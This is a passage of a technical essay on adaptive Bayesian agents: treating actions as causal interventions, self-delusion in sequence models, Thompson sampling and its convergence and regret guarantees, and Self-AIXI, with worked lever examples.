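The first column gives what an onlooker should expect from an expert who knows which world it is in and pulls the better lever. The second gives what the agent should expect from itself, since a lever chosen by coin toss wins half the time on average over the two worlds. Ortega and Braun show that plain averaging minimises the expected relative entropy from the components, provided that the components themselves generate the histories. They don't generate the agent's histories, because the agent acts without knowing θ.

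The error does not depend on the policies being so rigid. Suppose that each component pulls its better lever with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The weight of world 1 then develops as follows:

| History | Conditioning on everything | Intervening on actions |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| L, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| L, 0, L | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| L, 0, L, 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

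Under plain conditioning, pulling L multiplies the odds of world 1 by nine, and losing with L divides them by only three. After losing twice with L, the agent is therefore 90% confident that L is the better lever.

This agent still tries the other lever occasionally, so it may recover from a bad start, but it may not. Once it is nearly certain of the wrong world, it pulls the wrong lever nine times in ten, and the odds in favour of that world grow by a geometric average of about 3.3 times per turn. If the components pulled their better lever less than three-quarters of the time, the observations would outweigh the actions on average, and even plain conditioning would eventually lead to the right world.

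*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) simulates a similar case with two components. One assigns probability 0.9 to the action 1 and 0.6 to the observation 1; the other assigns the same probabilities to the action 0 and the observation 0. A single action shifts the odds between them by a factor of nine, and a single observation by a factor of 1.5. The agent that conditioned on its actions settled on the right component in some runs and the wrong one in others. The agent that treated its actions as interventions always settled on the right one, but took longer because it learned only from the observations, which were weak evidence.

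### Seeing and doing

Ortega explains interventions with a tree of three random stages. Two glass urns stand side by side, the left with three black balls and one white, and the right with three white and one black. First, someone swaps the urns with probability 1/2. Next, a random device picks one of the two positions, choosing the mostly black urn with probability 3/4. Finally, someone draws a ball from the picked urn.

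Suppose we see the device pick the left position. To update, we delete every path through the tree that goes right at the second stage and rescale the rest. The remaining paths without a swap have total probability 12/32, and those with a swap have 4/32. The probability that nobody swapped the urns therefore rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the probability of a black ball is 5/8.

Now suppose we push the device aside and pick the left position ourselves. This changes the tree by giving the branch "left" probability 1 and "right" probability 0 at each second-stage node, while all other branches keep their probabilities. The chance that nobody swapped the urns is still 1/2, and the probability of a black ball is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. Seeing the pick changes our beliefs about both earlier and later stages, whereas making the pick changes only our beliefs about later ones.

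Judea Pearl's do-operator carries out the same operation on a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The joint probability is a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its direct causes. For one turn of the lever mixture it is

P(θ, a, o) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

Writing do(a) means setting the action to a by choice. This removes the arrow from θ to the action and deletes the action's own factor:

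P(θ, o | do(a)) = P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

Summing over o leaves P(θ), so the action by itself has taught the agent nothing about θ.

The action still matters to the inference after the factor is deleted. Ortega and Braun imagine a statistician who observes one number from an unknown source, uses her model to make up a second, and feeds it to the source, which produces a third number in response. She learns nothing about the source from the number she made up, but she needs it to interpret the response. Similarly, a win is evidence for world 1 after a pull of L and for world 2 after a pull of R.

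Predicting the effect of an intervention also requires more than a table of joint probabilities. A machine could wait for the first pull and then make the lever just pulled the better one. The pairs "L, world 1" and "R, world 2" would each have probability 1/2, as in the original mixture under plain averaging. But in this case choosing L causes world 1, so an agent that chooses L is right to predict a win with probability 3/4.

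The designer's choice of hidden parameter matters for a similar reason. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, note that all the hidden states of a model can be merged into one without changing the probabilities of any actions or observations. In the lever example, this would turn the whole plain-averaging law into a single component. The action would then have no θ to reveal, so intervening on L would again give the mistaken win probability of 3/4. They say that how to divide uncertainty between hidden states and randomness in the environment is an open question. Deriving a behavioural model from a belief model therefore depends on the causal structure assigned to the mixture as well as on its probabilities.

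### The induced I/O model

Ortega defines the I/O model induced by a Bayesian I/O model as the one that treats all past actions as interventions. Write ĥ for the history h with its actions treated this way, and âₜ for the latest action treated likewise. His theorem is that

P(aₜ | ĥ) = Σ P(θ | ĥ) P(aₜ | θ, h),

P(oₜ | ĥâₜ) = Σ P(θ | ĥ) P(oₜ | θ, h, aₜ),

with both sums over θ, and that after t turns the weights are

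P(θ | â₁o₁…âₜoₜ) = P(θ) P(o₁…oₜ ‖ θ, a₁…aₜ) / Σ P(θ′) P(o₁…oₜ ‖ θ′, a₁…aₜ),

with the sum over all values θ′. The double-bar product contains only probabilities of observations, so the components' action probabilities don't enter the weights.

The proof starts from the causal order, in which θ comes first and the symbols follow one at a time. The joint probability of θ and a history is

P(θ) × P(a₁ | θ) × P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × P(a₂ | θ, a₁o₁) × P(o₂ | θ, a₁o₁a₂) × ….

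Intervening on the actions replaces each action factor with 1 for the action that the agent took. This leaves P(θ) times the observation factors, and dividing this product by its sum over all values of θ gives the weights.

We compute the predictions by averaging over θ. Once θ is fixed, an action gives no evidence about hidden causes, so each component assigns the next symbol the same probability whether we treat past actions as interventions or as observations. Choosing aₜ doesn't change the weights either, so both formulas use the same weights.

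Ordinary conditioning would keep the action factors. Its weights are proportional to

P(θ) × P(a₁…aₜ ‖ θ, o₁…oₜ₋₁) × P(o₁…oₜ ‖ θ, a₁…aₜ).

The two derivations differ by one factor, the probability that the component's policy would have taken the agent's actions. If all components share one policy, this factor cancels, as it did in the mixtures over environments, so the derivations agree for AIXI. Ortega concludes that this is why causality plays no part in the design of agents that maximise expected utility. In reinforcement learning, an action is usually an index that selects one distribution of observations from a family. Such a model assigns the action no probability, so the action can't count as evidence.

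The theorem also extends the earlier guarantee about predictions. The intervened weights equal those of a mixture over the environments alone, so if the true environment is among the components, the total expected squared error of the predictions is still at most ln [1/P(θ*)], whatever policies the components contain. Plain conditioning loses this guarantee. In world 2, a lever agent that has settled on L predicts a win with probability 3/4 on every turn, when the true probability is 1/4. The mixture still dominates the correct component, but the agent's actions don't follow that component's policy, so the proof no longer applies.

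The bound covers only predictions, not whether the actions also approach those of the right policy. Ortega studies that question for the Bayesian control rule, his name for choosing actions with the probabilities P(aₜ | ĥ).

### Delusions in sequence models

The same mistake can occur without an explicit mixture. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict the next symbol from records of people or machines at work. If those people or machines knew something that the records leave out, the model in effect averages over what they might have known. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse what happens when such a model acts by sampling its own predictions, and call the resulting errors self-delusions.

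In the paper's smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on the prize's location, learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize, which is true when the expert chooses. When the model picks a box itself, it still predicts the prize with certainty, though the true chance is 1/2.

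They also simulated the imitation of an expert on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. In three runs of about twenty pulls, the imitator conditioned on its own actions and settled on a wrong arm twice. In three runs where it treated its actions as interventions, it came to favour the best arm every time. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic resembles that of the levers. When the imitator conditions on its own actions, each pull multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by six, while a loss divides them by only three.

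For a language model, the words it generates are actions, and the words a user types are observations. The hidden θ is whatever the writers of the training text knew or intended but didn't write down. To avoid delusions, the model should update its belief in each θ using the probability that θ gives to the user's words, but not the probability that θ gives to the model's own words. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the failure with an imagined restaurant assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it to tacos twice, but the assistant goes back to cheeseburgers each time the customer asks again.

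When the observations reveal θ, conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same predictions, because the action adds no information about θ. The predictions differ most when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more.

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy for training, which they call counterfactual teaching. An expert who knows θ watches the agent act. At each step the agent samples an action, which is added to the history, but the training signal depends on the probability the agent gave to the action the expert would have taken. The agent learns what an expert would do after a history produced by an agent that doesn't know θ.

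Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the agent pulls L where the recorded expert pulled R, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and another recording that begins with L may come from the other world. Ortega and colleagues left imitation from recordings alone as an open problem. Research on imitation still starts by distinguishing the observational distribution of the demonstrations from the interventional distribution that the imitator's own policy produces. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), for example, draws this distinction and notes that hidden variables can make the two distributions differ substantially.

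In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) suggest retraining the model on its own actions and their results, which needs no informed expert. They trained Decision Transformers, sequence models that predict actions given a desired reward, on simple games. The models showed delusions, which retraining reduced. The lever example shows why this can work. In records of an agent that picks its first lever by coin toss, L wins half the time on the first pull, so a model trained on these records correctly predicts 1/2.

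This seems to contradict a warning by Ortega and colleagues that retraining a language model on its own text only confirms its delusions. But Douglas and colleagues' records include the environment's response to each action, which is missing from text that a model has generated alone.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error, in which an action misleads the model about its own later actions. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and all others lose. Among random players who win, two-thirds started with a heart. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would always complete the three diamonds if it started with one. In effect, it treats a diamond as a sign that the player is choosing at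 random. Retraining again helps, raising the probability of starting with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3, then to 4/5, and eventually close to 1.

### Tests on language models

Experiments on language models have found behaviour that looks like self-delusion, but most of it has other possible explanations. The closest test is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025). They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city, then asked for a final answer, with the first answer either visible or hidden. In trials where the second prompt contained no new information, showing the first answer should have made no difference, since the model had produced it from its own probabilities.

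Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most, had a final confidence that was almost exactly right on average when its first answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high when that answer was visible. Over all trials, including those with advice from a supposed second model, it changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. An agent that took its own action as evidence would behave like this.

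Two other findings fit less well. The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, but a system that treated the answer as evidence about the city should have responded to it in both cases. Gemma 3 12B also adjusted its confidence too much when it received opposing advice, by about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule allows with its first answer hidden and twice as much with the answer visible. The lever agent, by contrast, responds too little to contrary evidence. Kumaran and colleagues explain the bias as a drive to stay consistent with earlier commitments, which accounts better for the effect of attribution.

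Slot-machine experiments also show models repeating themselves. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that the small model Gemma2 2B became more certain of an action the more often it appeared in the context, even when the action gave low rewards. The larger Gemma2 27B mostly avoided this but settled too early on the best action it had tried. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose between two equally good arms. At one setting, Gemini-2.5 chose the first arm on 61% of pulls, with a spread of 44 percentage points between runs, compared with 18 for humans. This large spread suggests that many runs stayed almost entirely with one arm. Early wins contributed to this, so the model was not responding only to its own past choices.

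Past mistakes have a similar effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted errors in a model's earlier turns. The more errors it planted, the less accurate the model was a hundred turns into the task, and larger models were also affected. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks. Self-delusion is one possible reason. In human writing, a string of errors is good evidence that the writer will make more, and a model may apply this inference to itself. But it may also copy the pattern of the errors. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to present the same text once as the model's own output and once as the work of an informed source.

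### When an action is evidence

The case for intervention assumes that θ influences the agent's choice only through the observations. This assumption sometimes fails, as it does for the earlier agent that draws "always L" or "always R" at random and keeps to it. Conditioning on the first pull is correct for that agent, because the drawn plan caused the pull. Under intervention, the weights of the two plans would never change, because the plans make no predictions about observations. The agent would therefore draw a new plan on every turn. The right treatment depends on whether θ stands for something that produces the agent's actions or for a fact the agent would need to know to act well.

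Everitt and colleagues study agents that are themselves part of the environment, so that a hidden state s may affect both what the agent does and what it then perceives. Their model for a single decision has the same form as the lever mixture:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a),

where e is what the agent perceives. The difference lies in the meaning of P(a | s). In the lever mixture it describes what an informed agent would do, while here it describes how the hidden state actually influences this agent. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by conditioning on it, and causal decision theory by intervening.

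In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Suppose the two predictions are equally likely beforehand and the predictor errs 1% of the time. An agent that conditions on its own action expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. A causal agent, which intervenes on its action instead, expects $500,000 and $501,000, so it takes both boxes and usually ends up with $1,000.

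The opposite happens in the toxoplasmosis problem. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. The evidential agent refuses because petting would be a sign of infection, though refusing does not prevent infection. Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its agents obtain. By that standard, evidential theory does better in the first problem and causal theory does better in the second. They regard neither theory as the final answer.

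Their causal agent also differs from Ortega's in that it intervenes only on the action it is about to take. After taking the action, it conditions on it as it does on the rest of the history. In the softer lever example, such an agent predicts a win with probability 1/2 when it considers pulling L. After it has pulled L and lost, it gives world 1 a weight of 0.75, whereas Ortega's agent gives it 0.25.

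Either figure can be right, depending on how the lever was chosen. Suppose a technician who knows which world the agent is in has rigged the agent's motor to pull the better lever nine times in ten, whatever the agent intends. A pull of L is then good evidence for world 1, and the correct weight after a loss is 0.75. If the agent instead picked the lever by flipping its own coin, the pull is no evidence about which world it is in, and the correct weight is 0.25.

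A designer who suspects tampering of this kind could give the agent's command and the lever's movement separate symbols, treating the command as an intervention and the movement as an observation. The brain may do something similar. Ortega and colleagues mention that the motor system sends the senses a copy of each command, which keeps the brain from mistaking the body's own movements for outside events. One hypothesis is that this is why people can't tickle themselves. Separate symbols wouldn't settle Newcomb's problem, though, because in that problem the prediction is correlated with the command itself. Some later universal agents therefore treat their own actions as evidence.

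## The Bayesian control rule: acting by sampling from the mixture

Under the Bayesian control rule, the agent samples its action from the induced I/O model's distribution P(aₜ | ĥ), where ĥ is the history with its actions treated as interventions. This distribution is the posterior-weighted average of the components' action distributions, but the agent doesn't need to compute it. It can sample θ from the current posterior, sample an action from that component's policy, and discard θ. The agent updates its posterior weights only when the observation arrives, and then samples a new θ.

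In the lever example, the agent pulls L with probability equal to the weight of world 1. After a loss with L, it pulls L again with probability 1/4, whereas the Bayes-optimal policy always switches to R.

The randomness lowers the agent's expected number of wins. After any first pull, the favoured lever wins with probability 5/8 and the other with probability 3/8. The rule chooses the favoured lever with probability 3/4, so the second pull wins with probability 3/4 × 5/8 + 1/4 × 3/8 = 9/16. The agent's expected total over two pulls is 1/2 + 9/16 = 17/16 wins, against 18/16 for the Bayes-optimal policy.

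The gap stays small no matter how long the interaction lasts, because both agents become nearly certain of the right world. Over an endless interaction, the Bayes-optimal policy pulls the wrong lever twice on average, and the rule does so about 2.6 times. Each wrong pull reduces the expected number of wins by 0.5, so the rule's expected total is about 0.3 lower.

### The model closest to the right component

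Ortega and Braun derive the rule for a designer who must build a single agent without knowing which environment was drawn from the prior P(θ). They look for the I/O model M that minimises the expected relative entropy from the component for the true environment.

For the action in a given turn, the quantity to minimise is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_h P(ĥ | θ) Σ_a P(a | θ, h) log [P(a | θ, h) / M(a | h)].

The innermost sum is the relative entropy between the component's action probabilities and the agent's. As before, P(ĥ | θ) contains only the probabilities of the observations in h.

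The logarithm of the ratio is a difference of two logarithms, and only the second contains M. By Bayes' rule, P(θ) P(ĥ | θ) equals P(ĥ) P(θ | ĥ). Summing over θ then leaves

−Σ_h P(ĥ) Σ_a P(a | ĥ) log M(a | h)

to be minimised. Each history has its own inner sum, which is smallest when M(a | h) = P(a | ĥ). This is the Bayesian control rule. The factor P(ĥ) only sets how much each history counts, so it doesn't affect the answer. The same steps for observations give the induced input model.

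After a loss with L, for example, the right action is L with probability 1/4 and R with probability 3/4. If the agent pulls L with probability p, its expected relative entropy is

1/4 × log₂(1/p) + 3/4 × log₂(1/(1 − p)).

This is 0.81 bits at p = 1/4 and 1 bit at p = 1/2. It is infinite for the Bayes-optimal choice, p = 0, because that choice rules out an action that may be the right one. Yet p = 0 wins more often, with probability 5/8 rather than 9/16. Being close to the right component is therefore a different goal from winning as often as possible. On his web page *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule*, Ortega describes the rule as optimal for compressing a record of actions and observations, but not for maximising expected utility.

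The same minimisation leads to plain averaging when past actions count as evidence, so the argument supports the rule only for someone who already accepts treating those actions as interventions. The argument also makes no direct use of rewards. In his thesis, Ortega derives the rule from a more general principle of bounded rationality, and the solution is the same for every utility function. The designer's goals enter only through the components' policies, which may maximise reward but could also come from recordings of robots at work.

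One can also measure how many extra bits the rule needs to encode a history, compared with the right component. Veness, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, bound this number by

−log₂ P(θ*) − Σ log₂ P(θ* | ĥ),

where θ* is the right component and the sum runs over the histories before each action. The first term covers the observations and the second the actions. For histories that the right component generates in the lever example, the first term is 1 bit, and the second averages about 6 bits over an endless interaction. The cost per turn therefore falls to zero.

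Ortega and Braun value the rule mainly because it postpones a decision. In *Adaptive Coding of Actions and Observations* (2012), they call it statistically wasteful to calculate an optimal policy before any data support the model behind it. They also suggest treating each step of a calculation as an interaction, since each step reduces uncertainty about what to do.

### Thompson sampling

The idea of acting on a randomly drawn belief is much older. In 1933, William Thompson considered how to compare two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. He suggested that if one drug is better with probability P, a share P of the next patients should receive it and the rest the other. As Ortega and Braun explain, this keeps a good drug in the trial even if its early results happen to be poor.

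*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines Thompson sampling as taking each action with the probability that it is optimal, and describes it as a common approximation to full Bayesian planning, which takes too much computation. Veness and colleagues point out that the Bayesian control rule is the same method when each component's policy maximises expected utility in its own environment. The rule is more general because it also allows policies obtained in other ways. Ortega and Braun's 2010 paper never mentions Thompson sampling. Ortega writes on his page that, as far as he knows, the name only caught on later.

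Thompson sampling resembles probability matching, a habit psychologists have found in people and animals. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads three-quarters of the time may guess heads on three-quarters of the tosses. These guesses are right with probability 5/8, while guessing heads every time is right with probability 3/4. Thompson sampling gives up accuracy in the same way, but its probabilities change as evidence comes in, and the loss disappears as one component's weight approaches 1.

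### A bet with uncertain beliefs

Ortega suggests that random beliefs may have an advantage beyond saving computation. He starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and ambiguity, where they aren't. In Ortega's version, ambiguity concerns probabilities outside the decision maker's own beliefs.

His example is a bet that pays $1 for correctly predicting a coin toss. The coin lands heads with probability either 1/4 or 3/4. One bettor thinks the second possibility has probability 3/4, so he averages the two and gives heads the probability

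1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 5/8.

One bettor chooses heads and expects to win 5/8 of a dollar. With probability 1/4, a second bettor "finds himself believing" that the chance of heads is 1/4, and with probability 3/4, that it is 3/4. In either case he bets on the side he thinks more likely and expects to win 3/4 of a dollar. Ortega concludes that the second bettor has the higher subjective expected utility.

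The figure of 3/4 evaluates each bet using the same belief that led to it. What the bettor actually wins depends on how his belief relates to the coin. Suppose the coin's bias has the same probabilities as the belief, 1/4 and 3/4, but is drawn independently of it. The bettor chooses heads with probability 3/4 and tails with probability 1/4, so his true expected payoff is

3/4 × 5/8 + 1/4 × 3/8 = 9/16.

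This is less than the first bettor's 5/8. If the belief matches the coin with probability m, the expected payoff is 1/4 + m/2. Independent draws match with probability 5/8. The second bettor does better than the first only if m is above 3/4, and his expected payoff reaches 3/4 only if his belief always matches the coin.

Ortega's defence is that a decision maker has only subjective beliefs in practice. But a designer who builds an agent with randomly drawn beliefs also has beliefs about the coin, and by those beliefs the agent gets 9/16. The second lever pull under the rule is the same bet. Drawing θ from the posterior gives the agent no information about the world, and its choices improve only as observations bring the posterior closer to the truth.

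### Conditions for convergence

The bound on prediction errors does not determine whether the rule's action probabilities approach those of the right policy. Ortega says that in general they do not, but he proves that they do with probability one if there are finitely many components and two conditions hold.

The proof follows the evidence for the right component, θ*, against a rival, θ:

dₜ = Σ ln [P(o | θ*, h, a) / P(o | θ, h, a)],

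with the sum over all turns up to t. The rival's weight is at most e^(−dₜ) times P(θ)/P(θ*), so it vanishes if dₜ grows without limit. In world 1, each pull adds ln 3 to the evidence against world 2 with probability 3/4 and subtracts ln 3 with probability 1/4. The average gain is about 0.55 per pull.

In other environments, how fast the evidence grows depends on the actions. Ortega imagines two hypotheses, the true one and a rival, that agree about one region of the environment and differ about another. If the rival's policy stays in the first region, following it will never produce evidence against the rival. The true hypothesis's policy may lead into the second region, but only if the agent follows it long enough, and the agent doesn't know how long that is. Ortega therefore divides the evidence into one part for each policy, according to which policy the agent drew in each turn.

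His first condition, bounded variation, limits how far each part may stray from its expected value. For any small probability δ there must be a constant C such that the part stays within C of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ, however many turns have passed. Ortega and Braun say this condition is meant to ensure that the agent can recover from early mistakes. The right component then keeps some positive weight, so the agent keeps drawing it, sometimes for many turns in a row. Any rival that predicts noticeably different observations under the right policy eventually loses its weight.

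The remaining components make the same predictions as the right one about everything its policy brings about. The second condition, consistency, requires their policies to match the right component's policy in the long run. To see why this is needed, suppose levers L and R each win half the time in both of two possible worlds. The worlds differ only in a third lever, which never wins in one and wins a quarter of the time in the other. A designer pairs one world with the policy "always L" and the other with "always R". The agent never pulls the third lever, so its weights never change and it keeps choosing between L and R at random. This doesn't reduce how often it wins, but its action probabilities don't converge to those of the right policy.

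Bounded variation is very restrictive. In the two-lever example, the evidence after n pulls has a standard deviation of about 0.95√n, which eventually exceeds any constant. Ortega acknowledges that "simple Bernoulli processes" (independent yes-or-no outcomes with fixed odds) "do not fulfill this property". In the journal paper, Ortega and Braun nevertheless describe their assumptions as mild. Hutter suggested to Ortega that C could probably be allowed to grow more slowly than the number of turns. This would allow fluctuations of order √n.

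The lever agent's action probabilities still converge to those of the right policy, because every pull is equally informative and so, by the law of large numbers, the evidence for the right world grows without limit. Part of Ortega's argument also holds without bounded variation, because the true component's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior weight, whatever actions the agent takes.

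Ordinary slot-machine problems can fail the consistency condition too. An agent that only pulls L can't distinguish the third lever world from world 1. R always wins in the third world, so the best policy there is to pull R. If world 1 is the true one, an agent following the rule still learns the difference, because it pulls R whenever it draws the third world, and a single loss rules that world out. Ortega's theorem doesn't cover this case because it uses only evidence gathered under the true world's policy, while here the evidence comes from following the third world's policy.

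### The 2010 experiments

Ortega and Braun first tested the rule on a bandit problem, a slot machine with ten levers. Each lever had its own chance of winning, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of each run. The agent started with a uniform prior over each lever's chance of winning, so after r wins and f losses with a lever, its posterior was a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and f + 1. On each turn, the agent drew one number from each lever's posterior and pulled the lever with the highest number.

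The convergence theorem does not cover this experiment, because the outcomes are Bernoulli processes and there are infinitely many components. Ortega and Braun compared the rule with two other methods over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each. One was an ε-greedy agent, which usually pulls the lever with the best record but occasionally pulls one at random. The other used Gittins indices, scores calculated in advance that give the best policy for discounted rewards under a known prior.

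The ε-greedy agent soon reached an acceptable level but then stalled, pulling the best lever only 60% of the time. Its rate of random pulls started at about 0.1 and decayed by 1% a turn, giving only about ten random pulls per run, or one per lever. It was therefore a fairly weak baseline, although Ortega and Braun had tuned its settings. The Gittins agent did much better than the Bayesian control rule early on, but both reached essentially the same level. The Gittins indices took several hours to compute, while the rule needed no advance calculation. In a later simulation on Ortega's page, Thompson sampling came very close to the Gittins policy and clearly beat UCB1, which favours rarely tried levers.

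The other experiment used a 7 × 7 grid in which the agent had to find a goal. Reaching it earned a reward of 2.5 and moved the agent to a random square. The agent also earned 1 for crossing certain one-way barriers, so it could settle for circling through these instead. One move in ten didn't take the agent to the intended square. The comparison method was R-learning, which learns the value of each action relative to the average reward. Its exploration setting, C, controls how strongly it favours actions it has seldom tried.

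| Method | Average reward per step at the end |
|---|---|
| Bayesian control rule | 0.358 |
| R-learning, C = 5 | 0.205 |
| R-learning, C = 30 | 0.306 |
| R-learning, C = 200 | 0.231 |

With the two lower settings, R-learning improved faster at first, but the Bayesian control rule overtook it after about 125,000 steps. The results are averages over ten runs per method. Each component was a table of action values with an average reward, which is simpler than a full I/O model. All components gave the same probabilities to the agent's next position, so only rewards changed their weights. The agent sampled approximately from the posterior, assuming normally distributed noise in the rewards.

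Ortega and Braun later used components with different causal structures. In their example, a green light and a red light tend to be on together, and either the green light controls the red one or the reverse. Seeing both lights on leaves the two hypotheses equally likely. If the agent switches the green light on itself, the red light comes on with probability 3/4 when green controls red and 1/2 otherwise, so seeing the red light come on raises the probability that green controls red from 1/2 to 3/5. In simulations, the agent identified the direction of control by sampling a hypothesis and operating the switch prescribed by that hypothesis.

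### Later guarantees

The usual measure of success in bandit problems is regret, the expected reward that an agent loses by not always choosing the best action. Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal (2012, 2017) proved regret bounds for the Beta version of Thompson sampling that Ortega and Braun had simulated. For fixed odds and a single best lever, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of pulls. These bounds provide the guarantee for the ten-lever experiment that Ortega's theorem could not. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) applies Agrawal and Goyal's results to an algorithm for several simultaneous goals.

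Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy (2016) relate regret to information. On each turn, one divides the square of the expected loss by the amount the agent expects to learn about which action is best. If this ratio never exceeds Γ, the regret over T turns, averaged over the prior, is at most

√(Γ × H × T),

where H is the entropy of the prior over the best action (its uncertainty, here in natural logarithms). An agent can therefore lose a lot on a turn only if it also learns a lot. For the two levers, the ratio is highest on the first pull, at about 0.48, and H is ln 2. The bound for 100 pulls is about 5.8 wins, while the actual regret is about 1.3. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) adapts this argument to problems in which the agent can set some variables but not others.

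Making a new draw on every turn does little harm with a slot machine, which pays out after a single pull, but it can do great harm when a reward requires a long sequence of actions. In Ortega's example, one environment gives a reward after k consecutive actions A, and any B sends the agent back to the start. The other environment swaps A and B. The agent learns nothing until it has taken the same action k times in a row, so until then it keeps choosing A or B with equal probability. A run of k equal choices takes 2ᵏ − 1 turns on average, which is over a million for k = 20. The Bayes-optimal agent repeats one action and learns which environment it is in after 20 turns.

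Ortega mentions that the agent could follow each draw for several turns, though this may also fail if the required sequence keeps getting longer. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) develops this approach. Its agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for enough turns to cover nearly all of the discounted future reward, and then draws again. In the example above, following each draw for k turns would settle the question in k turns.

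This changes the behavioural model but not the belief model. If the lever agent holds each draw for two turns, it repeats its first pull whatever happens. Its expected number of wins over two pulls is then 1, compared with 17/16 if it draws again before the second pull.

Leike and colleagues prove that for any countable class containing the true environment, the expected gap between their agent's value and the best value attainable from its current history goes to zero. They need neither a finite class nor Ortega's two conditions, which they call "arguably quite strong". Their proof compares the true environment μ with a drawn environment ρ that has kept its weight:

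best value in μ ≈ value of μ's best policy in ρ ≤ best value in ρ ≈ value of ρ's best policy in μ.

The two approximations hold because the agent has a lasting chance of drawing each environment and following its policy. If μ and ρ predicted different results for either policy, the agent would eventually observe the difference and ρ would lose weight. The middle step holds because no policy does better in ρ than ρ's optimal policy.

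Leike and colleagues present this as an answer to the bad priors that can trap AIXI. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI from ever pulling R, but an agent that samples will sooner or later draw an environment without the threatened punishment, pull R and find out whether the threat is real. If it is, pulling R ruins the agent, yet the agent is still optimal afterwards under the theorem, as it is under the one for BayesExp. To show that regret grows more slowly than time, they therefore also assume that the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

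The gap goes to zero on average, but not necessarily in every run. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a class of environments in which a certain detour becomes worthwhile from a different time onwards in each, except for one environment where it never does. If that one is the true environment, the agent can never rule out that the detour will become worthwhile later. It keeps trying the detour, less and less often, and loses reward each time.

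The same thesis gives a bandit problem in which Thompson sampling performs poorly. One safe lever always gives a reward of 1 − ε. Exactly one of n other levers gives a reward of 1, and the rest give nothing. The safe lever is not the best in any component of the mixture, so Thompson sampling never pulls it, and tries about n/2 of the others before finding the one that gives a reward. For small ε and enough discounting, the Bayes-optimal policy keeps pulling the safe lever. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, this policy loses about 1 unit of reward over 100 turns, while Thompson sampling loses about 50.

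## Universal agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts observations with a mixture but chooses its actions by planning. Later designs let a universal agent also predict its own actions. Self-AIXI does this with two separate mixtures, one over policies and one over environments. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* use a single joint mixture over both, so an agent's own action can change what it believes about the world.

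### Self-AIXI

An agent that only plans has to search again after every observation, wasting most of its earlier work. Game-playing programs such as MuZero reduce this waste by training a network to predict the moves their search recommends. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to AIXI, replacing nearly all of its planning with self-prediction.

Self-AIXI has a mixture over environments, ξ, as AIXI does. It also has a mixture over policies,

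ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) π(a | h),

summed over all policies π in some class. After each action, the agent multiplies the weight ω of every policy by the probability that the policy gave to that action, and rescales. Observations change only the weights in ξ. Unlike the policies in the lever mixture, those in ζ are hypotheses about what actually produces the agent's actions, so the actions are real evidence about them.

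Let Q(h, a) be the expected discounted reward in ξ if the agent takes action a now and ζ chooses every action after that. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. It therefore maximises once per turn, whereas AIXI's recursion also maximises at every possible future decision.

Consider again the game in which L wins with probability 3/5 and R either always wins or never wins. Over two pulls, a planner starts with R, which is worth 13/10 expected wins against 6/5 for L. Suppose that ζ initially expects the second pull to be a coin toss, whatever happens on the first. Then

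Q(L) = 3/5 + 1/2 × 3/5 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 23/20,

Q(R) = 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/5 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 21/20.

Self-AIXI starts with L. Trying R would tell it which lever to pull next, but it doesn't expect to use the information.

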